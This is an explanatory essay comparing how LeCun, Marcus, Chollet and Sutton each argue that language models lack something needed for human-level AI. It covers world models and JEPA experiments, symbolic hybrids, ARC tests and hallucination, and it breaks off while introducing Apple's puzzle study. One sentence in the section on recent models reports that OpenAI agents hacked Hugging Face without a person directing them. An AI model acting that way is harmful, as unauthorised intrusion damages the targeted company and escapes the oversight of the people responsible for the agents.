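# What LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutton each say language models lack for human-level AI

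## What are these four researchers arguing about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a hypothetical machine with the range and adaptability of a human mind. Since about 2020, most companies trying to build one have relied on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training means adjusting them until the outputs are good. Language models have tended to improve with scaling, which means giving them more weights, more text and more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether scaling language models can produce AGI. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Richard Sutton are among the best-known people who say it can't. They come from different fields, and each thinks something different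 is missing.

### Who they are

LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use, as Dina notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI's risks in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In November 2025, after twelve years at Meta, he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised about $1 billion to build an alternative to language models.

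Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn language, and his 1992 monograph on children's language learning already discussed neural networks. He is now mainly an author and critic. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Hoffmann interviewed him about his book *Taming Silicon Valley* and the technical complaints behind it. He also writes a newsletter, has testified to the US Senate, and appeared on PBS News in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

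Chollet is a software engineer and researcher who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. In 2019 he proposed judging AI systems by how efficiently they learn new skills, and he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles, alongside the proposal. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle and game tests that grew out of ARC. He also co-founded Ndea, a research company that works on program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that reproduces given examples.

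Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. He has worked in Alberta since 2003, shared the 2024 Turing Award, and wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Many supporters of language models quote it in favour of scaling, so his opposition surprises them. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (The Next Web, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). Oak Lab is a business, and Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that it complements his non-profit work at the Openmind Research Institute.

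### How a language model is built and used

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

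The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the model over a huge body of recorded text, and at each position the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next. It computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The software then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. LeCun told the investor Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text. The model learns a good deal of grammar, facts and common patterns of argument, because they all help it guess the next token. The four researchers disagree about how much understanding of the world it gains along with them.

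To produce text, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions exist on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the software makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in the other answers less likely.

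Human judges can supply the scores, directly or through a second model that imitates their preferences. A computer can supply them when it can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. Such an automatic score is called a verifiable reward. Developers have used verifiable rewards to make reasoning-trained models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. The network does only a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out steps helps by giving it more computation, as well as a place to keep partial results. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a model that starts on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong, and tries another.

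A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The model outputs a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The harness also controls what the model sees and what it can keep in memory, which can change results a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on one of Chollet's tests with a harness that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

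A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can take into account new things a user tells it, but these stay in the context (the text the model is currently processing) and don't change its weights. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said the coding company Cursor is a partial exception because it updates its autocomplete model with data from many users. As he understands it, each update uses one large shared batch, so a single user still can't teach the model something of their own.

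As of December 2026, the newest leading models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). Models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. Recent advances in cryptography have led the US government and eight large technology companies to urge a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Progress is uneven, though. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways (*AI #197*, 2026). In October, LeCun pointed out in Seoul that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, while a teenager learns to drive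 in a few hours of practice (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

### Four different targets

The four critics disagree partly because they have different goals, so they would not all accept the same machine as a success.

Chollet's standard is how much experience a system needs to learn something new. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A program that takes ten million rounds to learn a card game that people pick up in ten falls short, even if it ends up playing very well. A list of the skills a system already has, however long, therefore can't show that it is generally intelligent, because the list leaves out how much experience each skill took to learn. Passing one of the foundation's tests was never meant to be the same as reaching AGI. The foundation describes the tests as a measure of the gap that remains between current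 AI and AGI, and it releases harder ones as models improve.

LeCun doesn't like the term AGI and prefers "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". He told Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, that the true mark of intelligence is solving new problems that one has not been trained to solve. This is close to Chollet's view, since both men care about how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. But LeCun's definition doesn't limit how much experience a system may use beforehand, and the word "superhuman" means that matching people is not the end point. He doesn't apply this definition strictly. His remark about teenage drivers is about efficiency, and he still uses human-level intelligence as a yardstick when he talks about timing. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced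 that they are on a good path towards it.

Sutton defines intelligence without reference to humans. According to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he told a conference in July 2026 that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. He had earlier told Patel that he liked a similar definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On this view a squirrel is intelligent, and Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand a person. A machine that passes every university exam might still have little intelligence in this sense if it isn't pursuing a goal.

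Patel objected that language models do have a goal, namely predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't qualify, because a system that predicts incoming tokens has no influence on them. Patel then brought up models trained with reinforcement learning to solve olympiad problems. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case, because the consequences of a step can be computed there, whereas in the physical world they have to be learned. His complaint about missing goals therefore fits a purely pretrained model much better than one trained to reason.

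Marcus argues that human-level AI must be reliable. In his 2023 post *no virginia agi is not imminent*, he disagreed with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Marcus thought this bar was far too low. He pointed out that most people are bad at long multiplication, and that nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than most people. His own definition, first offered about eighteen months earlier, was intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He also wanted a machine to identify the tasks it can't do and decline them.

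Marcus has not always stressed the same thing. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which he co-wrote with Hendrycks, Song and others, emphasizes breadth. It takes its components from a psychological theory of human cognitive abilities and gives each 10% of the total. But Marcus returned to his older concern when GPT-6 Astra did very well on Chollet's test in September 2026. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but denied that it was proof of AGI. He expected the model to do best where answers can be checked, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

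### The claim they share

All four deny that scaling alone will produce human-level AI, though none denies that language models are useful or that machines can become as intelligent as people. Sutton calls the models an amazing scientific breakthrough, and in the Sequoia Capital podcast he estimated that the skilful use of language makes up 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. He also thinks AGI may be five, ten or twenty years away, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. Chollet has been harsher about the industry. Before the results of 2026, he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

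The word "alone" makes the shared claim easy to defend and rather hard to test. The leading companies no longer rely on pretraining by itself. Their systems also learn by reinforcement, write out their reasoning, use tools and keep notes, so a critic can accept everything these systems have achieved and still say that scale was not the cause. The more specific claims about what has to be added are easier to prove wrong.

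LeCun says language models lack a world model, an internal component that predicts the results of actions so that the machine can plan by comparing outcomes before it acts. Marcus wants neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules, such as variables that can stand for anything. Chollet thinks the models lack efficient abstraction, the ability to work out the principle behind an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples. Sutton thinks a mind must keep learning from its own experience for as long as it runs, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting to the rewards.

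## What does LeCun say is missing?

LeCun says language models can't predict what their actions will do to the world, and that text is poor material to learn it from.

In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun recalled spending at least ten years on systems that predict video, hoping they would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. To his surprise, much the same method then worked far better on text. He attributes this to a vocabulary being a finite list, so a model can give every word on it a probability. With video, even a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 256^196,608 possible versions, and nobody knows how to spread probabilities usefully over them. So he thinks language models succeeded partly because text is unusually easy to predict. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026), a tutorial on LeCun's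 alternative design, adds that, in his view, people have already compressed what they know into language, so a model that predicts words learns how people communicate and not how objects behave.

### How much data does a child get?

LeCun often backs this up with a sum. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reported a recent version on 30 November 2026:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

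sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest language models get from pretraining on nearly all the public text on the internet. He counts the data that passes along a child's optic nerves during its first four years of waking life. He concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

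LeCun's sum is right, but it is weak support for his conclusion, because bytes measure storage and a byte can carry a lot of information or almost none. What a child sees in one second is nearly the same as what it saw the second before, while three bytes of text may hold part of a date that appears nowhere else. A fair comparison would leave out everything the learner could have guessed, which would probably shrink the visual total much more than the text total. A supporter of LeCun could answer that redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by prediction can only learn from the parts of a signal that can be predicted from other parts. That seems partly right, but it makes the argument depend much more on the structure of visual data than on the amount.

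People blind from birth are a bigger problem for the argument, because they reach ordinary human intelligence without ever receiving the 2 million bytes per second. A huge stream of visual data therefore isn't necessary, but text alone may still not be enough, since blind people also have touch, hearing and a body to move around.

One of LeCun's own projects supports the same conclusion. For *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta that included LeCun trained a model on more than a million hours of video. That is over sixty times the child's 16,000 hours, though in short, low-resolution clips. The model is still nowhere near as capable as a four-year-old, so the child must have some advantage besides the volume of video.

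### Answers without search

LeCun also told Manyika that a pure language model lacks search, which programs in classical AI use to solve new problems. In search, one component proposes solutions and another checks them. A chess program, for instance, looks at many possible lines of play and picks the one that scores best. A pure language model instead outputs one token after another and never compares whole answers, so it depends on having already learned how to respond. Because people can ask an endless variety of questions, some will always fall outside its training, and LeCun says the system then suddenly looks stupid.

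LeCun accepts that some systems go beyond pure language models by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to rate them. He calls this a very primitive form of search because it goes through strings of words. He thinks a machine should instead search among abstract representations of the situation, as he believes people do.

Reasoning-trained models try an approach, reject it and try another, all within one text, so they do search in language. LeCun may be right that this is inefficient, but he doesn't estimate how far it can go. The claim that language models don't search at all now applies only to models that few companies sell.

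LeCun's claim that language models can't foresee the results of actions is harder to judge. Huxiu described a 2024 experiment on a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when a detour was needed. It had apparently learned which directions tend to follow each other without building a usable map of the streets, which is the kind of failure LeCun has in mind. But the model was trained on little besides directions, so the result may not apply to a general model also trained on text about maps. Huxiu also quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complained that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. LeCun, though, defines it fairly precisely, as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action.

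### Do errors pile up?

In talks from 2023 on, LeCun gave a further reason to expect language models to fail. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. If errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun argues that if each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, a long enough answer should almost always be wrong, however small e is. With e = 0.001, the chance that an answer is correct is about 0.37 at 1,000 tokens and about 0.00005 at 10,000.

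Both assumptions are wrong. Errors aren't independent, because most tokens in a sentence are nearly determined by the text before them, and the risk is concentrated in a few real decisions, such as which method to use for a proof. Models also recover from errors. Suppose a model that has gone off course has a probability r of getting back on course at each later token. Over a long text, the share of time it spends off course settles at e/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that is about 2%, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. LeCun's formula is the special case where r is zero.

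LeCun's argument holds for a model that can't detect its own mistakes. It was a fair worry about the chatbots of early 2023, but it is much weaker for models that check their steps or run their own code. Such models now write many thousands of tokens on the way to a correct answer, which they could hardly ever do if LeCun's formula described them.

### Planning by optimisation

LeCun set out his alternative in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", a position paper from June 2022. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, quotes its aim: machines that learn more like animals and humans, and that act on built-in objectives instead of external rewards. The core of the design is a loop. For a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, it would go like this:

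1. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, the representation of the current state.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, such as a series of arm movements.
3. The predictor takes the current representation and the first action, and outputs the representation it expects next. It then applies the second action to that, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. A cost module gives the predicted states a number, which is low if they are good (the cup is on the shelf) and high if they are bad (the cup is on the floor).
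5. The system adjusts the actions and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
6. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

Planning here means finding the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The machine's designers can give it a new task by changing the cost, without changing the encoder or predictor. LeCun also wanted every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. It can then improve a plan step by step instead of guessing.

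In the 2022 design, the cost module has a fixed part, which represents basic drives such as avoiding damage, and a trained part, which estimates future costs. LeCun also wants a hierarchy of predictors, where the higher ones leave out detail and look further ahead. For example, someone travelling to another city decides to take a train, then how to get to the station, then how to leave the building, without planning each muscle movement in advance.

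### Why JEPA doesn't predict pixels

LeCun thinks the predictor should not predict pixels. In a video of a field, a model can predict where a thrown ball will go but not the position of each blade of grass. A model that has to output the whole picture devotes much of its capacity to the grass. LeCun often compares leaving out such detail to physics, where the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature without using the positions of its molecules.

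LeCun's proposed solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, it receives two related pieces of data, such as a video frame and the frame after it. An encoder turns each into a representation, and a predictor predicts the second representation from the first. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the distance between the predicted and actual representations. The encoder doesn't have to record every detail, such as the grass in a video, so it can drop whatever the predictor can't forecast.

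This freedom can lead to what researchers call representational collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output, such as a row of zeros, for every input. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. Assran and colleagues prevented this by using a copy of the encoder to produce the targets. The copy's weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights, and training never adjusts them directly. This method works in practice, though researchers don't fully understand why.

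Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, another project with LeCun among its authors, found a simpler method. Their training penalty has two terms:

penalty = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far the representations in a batch are from an even, bell-shaped cloud. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a single spike in every direction, so it gets a large penalty. The encoder therefore has to spread out its outputs, and the prediction term favors spreading them along features that help with forecasting.

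### What the world models can do so far

The V-JEPA 2 experiments are the best-known test of the whole idea on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of about a billion weights on the million hours of video, by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The recordings included the arm's movements, so this predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned what follows from each action. Its training used no information about what the task was or whether an attempt had succeeded.

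The team then ran it on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The system received a picture of the goal, and the cost of a plan was the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal picture. To find a good action, the software sampled hundreds of random ones, kept those with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones close to them, and repeated this ten times. The comparison was with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings before the team fine-tuned it on the collection that V-JEPA 2-AC used. Each figure is an average over 20 trials:

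| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The team also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video, as an alternative world model. Planning with it took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. These results support LeCun's claim that predicting every visual detail wastes effort, at least for planning.

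These are good results for so little robot data, but the robots planned over very short distances. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand at most about 13 cm. For pick-and-place, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the software switched from one to the next after a set number of steps. In effect, people did the higher-level planning that LeCun's hierarchy is meant to do. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. Octo dates from 2024, so we can't tell from this test how V-JEPA 2-AC would do against newer robots built on language models.

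The same encoder was also good at predicting what people would do next in kitchen videos. When a video stopped one second before a new action, the encoder's top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best system, which used a language model and had eight times as many weights, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

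The JEPA world models of 2026 take less compute and are easier to train, but they aren't much better at long plans. Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It makes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing system that uses a large pretrained vision model. In simulated tests, it did better than two other JEPA systems at pushing a block into place and at reaching with a jointed arm, and slightly worse than one of them at moving a cube in 3D. It did worse than both in the easiest of the four settings, where the agent only has to go from one room to another. The researchers suspect that SIGReg caused this, because it forces the representations to spread over many dimensions when the scene has very few.

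They also tested whether the model had learned any physics. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the gap between predicted and actual representations rose sharply in all three settings. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and could have been chance. So the model had learned to predict continuous motion. The researchers list short planning horizons as a limitation and suggest hierarchical models to address this, which LeCun proposed in 2022.

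*LeWAM* (October 2026) changes how the system plans. It trains one network both to predict the next state and to propose suitable actions. The network can then act directly on a proposal, or generate several and score them with its world model.

JEPA-Anything, which Huxiu reported on in September, applies the approach beyond robots. The company PhAI Labs and several universities tested it on seven kinds of system, including weather, molecules and patients. Compared with a standard JEPA, it cut the average squared error by about 39% on two fluid-flow problems and by 10.5% on a weather test, but it did worse at controlling one of three simulated walking robots. Its advantage on one of the fluid problems also shrank a lot when it had to predict 50 steps instead of 20. The team also trained it on simulated planetary orbits and found a relation in its internal states between an orbit's size and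 its frequency, with an exponent of −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law.

Most of this work has that last weakness. A world model that feeds its predictions back into itself accumulates errors, as LeCun said language models do. Maes and colleagues deal with this by carrying out only the first few actions of a plan, looking at the result and planning again. A language-model agent corrects its errors in much the same way when it runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the program, so compounding errors give no clear reason to prefer one design over the other.

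### A small text model against large ones

On 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun posted *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which extends the argument to text. The paper starts from Huh and colleagues' 2024 hypothesis that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as the networks get larger.

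To measure this, researchers take 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they list the ten other images that a vision model places closest to it. For its caption, they list the ten other captions that a text model places closest. The score is the average fraction of images on the first list whose captions are on the second, and random lists would score about 0.01. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text JEPA with 109 million weights, which scored 0.184. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

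The paper traces the difference to what each model learns to connect. The JEPA learned from pairs of texts that describe the same image in different words, so its encoder keeps the scene and drops the wording. A language model in effect learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject, so it uses part of its capacity on style. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation, meaning that all distances between items match.

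Their most convincing comparison changes only the training method. With the same network and texts, next-token prediction scored 0.111 and the JEPA scored 0.184. An earlier JEPA run had reached 0.109 with 42 times fewer training samples.

The comparison with the giant models is less clear-cut, because most of the JEPA's training texts came from an automatic image captioner that had learned from images paired with text. When the researchers used only the original web captions and paraphrases of them, the score fell to 0.060, from 0.107 with the captioner's texts. The small model was given no images, but its advantage over the giant models depended on a system that had been trained on them. That fits LeCun's view that models learn poorly from text alone, but it also means that his model learned indirectly from images.

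The paper doesn't prove that LeCun was right, although an AI influencer took it as proof, as Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*. The score measures whether two models group things alike, not whether a model can answer a question, solve a problem or make a plan. The text JEPA is an encoder that does none of these by itself. Balestriero and LeCun also note that their theory doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which are the ones LeCun needs for planning.

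Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points to follow-up work in which researchers argue that the hypothesis doesn't always hold. If it does hold, it also helps the case for language models. In November, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers took the internal direction for a word from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that can process images. The second model then reported seeing the object named by the word in that region. The text-only model had evidently learned something that lines up with sight. Together, the two papers suggest that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn about the visible world, but they don't support the stronger claim that it teaches a model nothing about it.

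### AMI Labs and LeCun's predictions

AMI Labs is LeCun's bet that this approach will scale. AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, his name for the kind of intelligence that people and animals have. Dina reported that he called language models a dead end at the RAISE conference in July 2026. He thinks a model that predicts the effects of interventions could be useful well beyond robotics, for example in treating patients, running factories or designing chemicals. But he told Manyika that the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that no small team working in secret will find them. His investors are therefore funding research whose main results don't exist yet. The published systems plan over a few seconds, mostly in simulations or on a tabletop.

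LeCun's record as a forecaster of language models is mixed. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He thought no text states this because it's too obvious. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. This counts against his reasoning as well as his example, since the models evidently learned an unstated fact about objects from things that people do write down.

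In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, LeCun predicted that within five years, by January 2030, nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. Almost two years later, language models are still at the centre of the leading products, and there is little sign of the change he expected. He may still be right, particularly if companies count heavily modified systems as something new, though that would make the forecast hard to judge. The forecast is also somewhat at odds with his caution at Brown University about the next five years, because the industry would be giving up language models while the evidence for their replacement was still coming in.

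## What does Marcus say is missing?

Marcus thinks language models lack symbols. These are discrete items, such as variables, that a rule can handle the same way whatever they stand for. The rule y = x + 2, for instance, works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with something closer to algebra or ordinary software, whereas LeCun would replace language models with a different kind of neural network.

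He came to this view by studying people. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) asks whether the mind manipulates symbols. *Cognitive Architecture*, its first chapter, splits that idea into three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- The mind represents relations between variables. English speakers can add "-ing" to any verb, even one they have just heard for the first time.
- The mind builds structured representations, in which parts fit inside larger parts. This lets people tell the book that is on the table from the table that is on the book, although the words are the same.
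- The mind keeps individuals apart from kinds. People can know things about Felix that aren't true of cats in general.

Some of his evidence comes from an experiment with seven-month-old babies, which he describes in *Relations between Variables*, the book's third chapter. The babies listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", or the pattern ABB. They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and paid attention for longer when the pattern had changed. They couldn't have done this by remembering particular syllables, so Marcus concluded that they had picked up an abstract pattern.

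### Why a network failed to copy odd numbers

In 1998, Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. He used only even numbers, which end in 0 when written in binary. The networks learned these and could copy even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on odd ones:

| Input | Correct output | Network's typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (even) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1100 (even) | 1100 | 1100 |
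| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

A person who sees a few examples guesses the rule f(x) = x and applies it to any number at once. The network gave each digit its own input node and its own output node, and the usual training method, backpropagation, adjusts a connection by:

change in weight = learning rate × error at the receiving node × activity of the sending node

The last input digit was always 0, so its node's activity was 0 and the connections leading from it never changed. The last output node's target was also always 0, so it learned to give 0 whatever the input. Its error depended only on its own target, so it could not use what the other three output nodes had learned about copying.

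Marcus agrees that the network's guess fits its training data, which included no numbers ending in 1. But he argues that people prefer the other guess, so a model of human thought has to explain why. He also gave a network an extra input that specified whether to copy a number or invert it (turn each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0). The network was trained to invert all 16 four-digit numbers but to copy only the even ones. It still couldn't copy 1111, even though it had been trained on plenty of numbers ending in 1.

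The network in Marcus's experiment failed to copy some numbers because of how it represented numbers and learned from them. With the right weights, the same network would copy every number correctly, and a network with a single node for the whole number and a connection weight of 1 always does. Marcus has never said that neural networks can't follow rules.

This limits what the example can show about language models, which reuse the same weights at every position in a text, so that what a model learns about a 1 in one place is available in all the others. Marcus warned in 2001 that his criticism covered only the networks of the time, called multilayer perceptrons. He has since widened it, telling the physicist Brian Greene in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* that neural networks still break down on problems far from their training data. The 1998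 result follows from the equations of backpropagation, but this broader claim is a generalisation from observed failures. It is also hard to test, because outsiders rarely know what a language model has trained on.

### A programme with four parts

In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Marcus turned this argument into a list of ten problems with deep learning as a whole. Among other things, he said that it needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure and can't easily use what people already know. He wanted to add to deep learning rather than abandon it.

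Two years later, Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, said what he would add. His main example of failure was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One test described a person who had left clothes at the dry cleaner the day before and hadn't collected them, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 continued, "at my mom's house", which was a place but the wrong one. Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, it answered seventeen rather than seven.

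The programme has four parts, and the dry-cleaning question shows what each would do:

1. A hybrid architecture joins a neural network to symbolic software. The network could turn the sentence into explicit statements.
2. Large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, would include the fact that things generally stay where people leave them until somebody moves them.
3. A cognitive model records the situation, for example "location of clothes = dry cleaner" and "collected = no". The system updates it as the story goes on.
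4. Reasoning combines the record with the general knowledge and concludes that the clothes are still at the dry cleaner.

Marcus's cognitive model is one version of what other researchers call a world model. LeCun's version is a list of numbers that a network learns from video, whereas Marcus wants explicit entries for people and things. He also doubts that video would have fixed GPT-2's shortcomings, since blind children develop rich internal models of the world.

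GPT-2's successors answer both questions easily, without being given an explicit record of clothes or frogs. Marcus predicted in 2020 that more data would leave such systems spotty and unreliable. They still make odd mistakes, but scaling fixed the particular failures he chose.

His case for hybrids has held up better. He noted in 2020 that Google Search combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts, and that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined them with a search through possible moves. A small recent example involves AlexNot, a program with no neural network, which Case and Danger tested on one of Chollet's puzzle sets in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached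 31.53% on the contest's own puzzles, better than either could do alone. The best language models have scored far higher on this kind of puzzle, though at much greater cost.

### Hallucination and the missing record

Language models sometimes state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Marcus thinks this happens because the models have no explicit record of facts that they can check and update.

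A database has a separate entry for each person, software can change one field without touching the rest, and an empty field means that the answer is unknown. A language model instead keeps what it has learned about millions of people in one shared set of weights. If a user asks where a little-known actor was born, the model may give a place that is likely for that sort of actor. It would then be treating an individual as a typical member of a kind, the confusion Marcus described in 2001. He told Hoffmann that the lack of such representations is also why nobody can simply tell a model not to hallucinate and expect that to work.

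Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI offered a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). No pattern in language predicts a person's birthday, so a model can know it only by having read it. They calculated that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can make hallucination worse, because most tests give no marks for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. If that is right, developers could reduce hallucination a lot by changing how they score answers, without building a database.

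The two explanations are compatible, since a system with an explicit record would also be able to detect which facts it lacked. But Kalai and colleagues' explanation is more precise because it predicts which facts a model will get wrong and roughly how often. Developers have adopted a loose form of Marcus's remedy by letting models search the web and other documents. This helps, but a model can still misreport what it finds.

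### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Marcus published a post titled "A knockout blow for LLMs?" about a controlled test by researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning-trained models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river under safety rules, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

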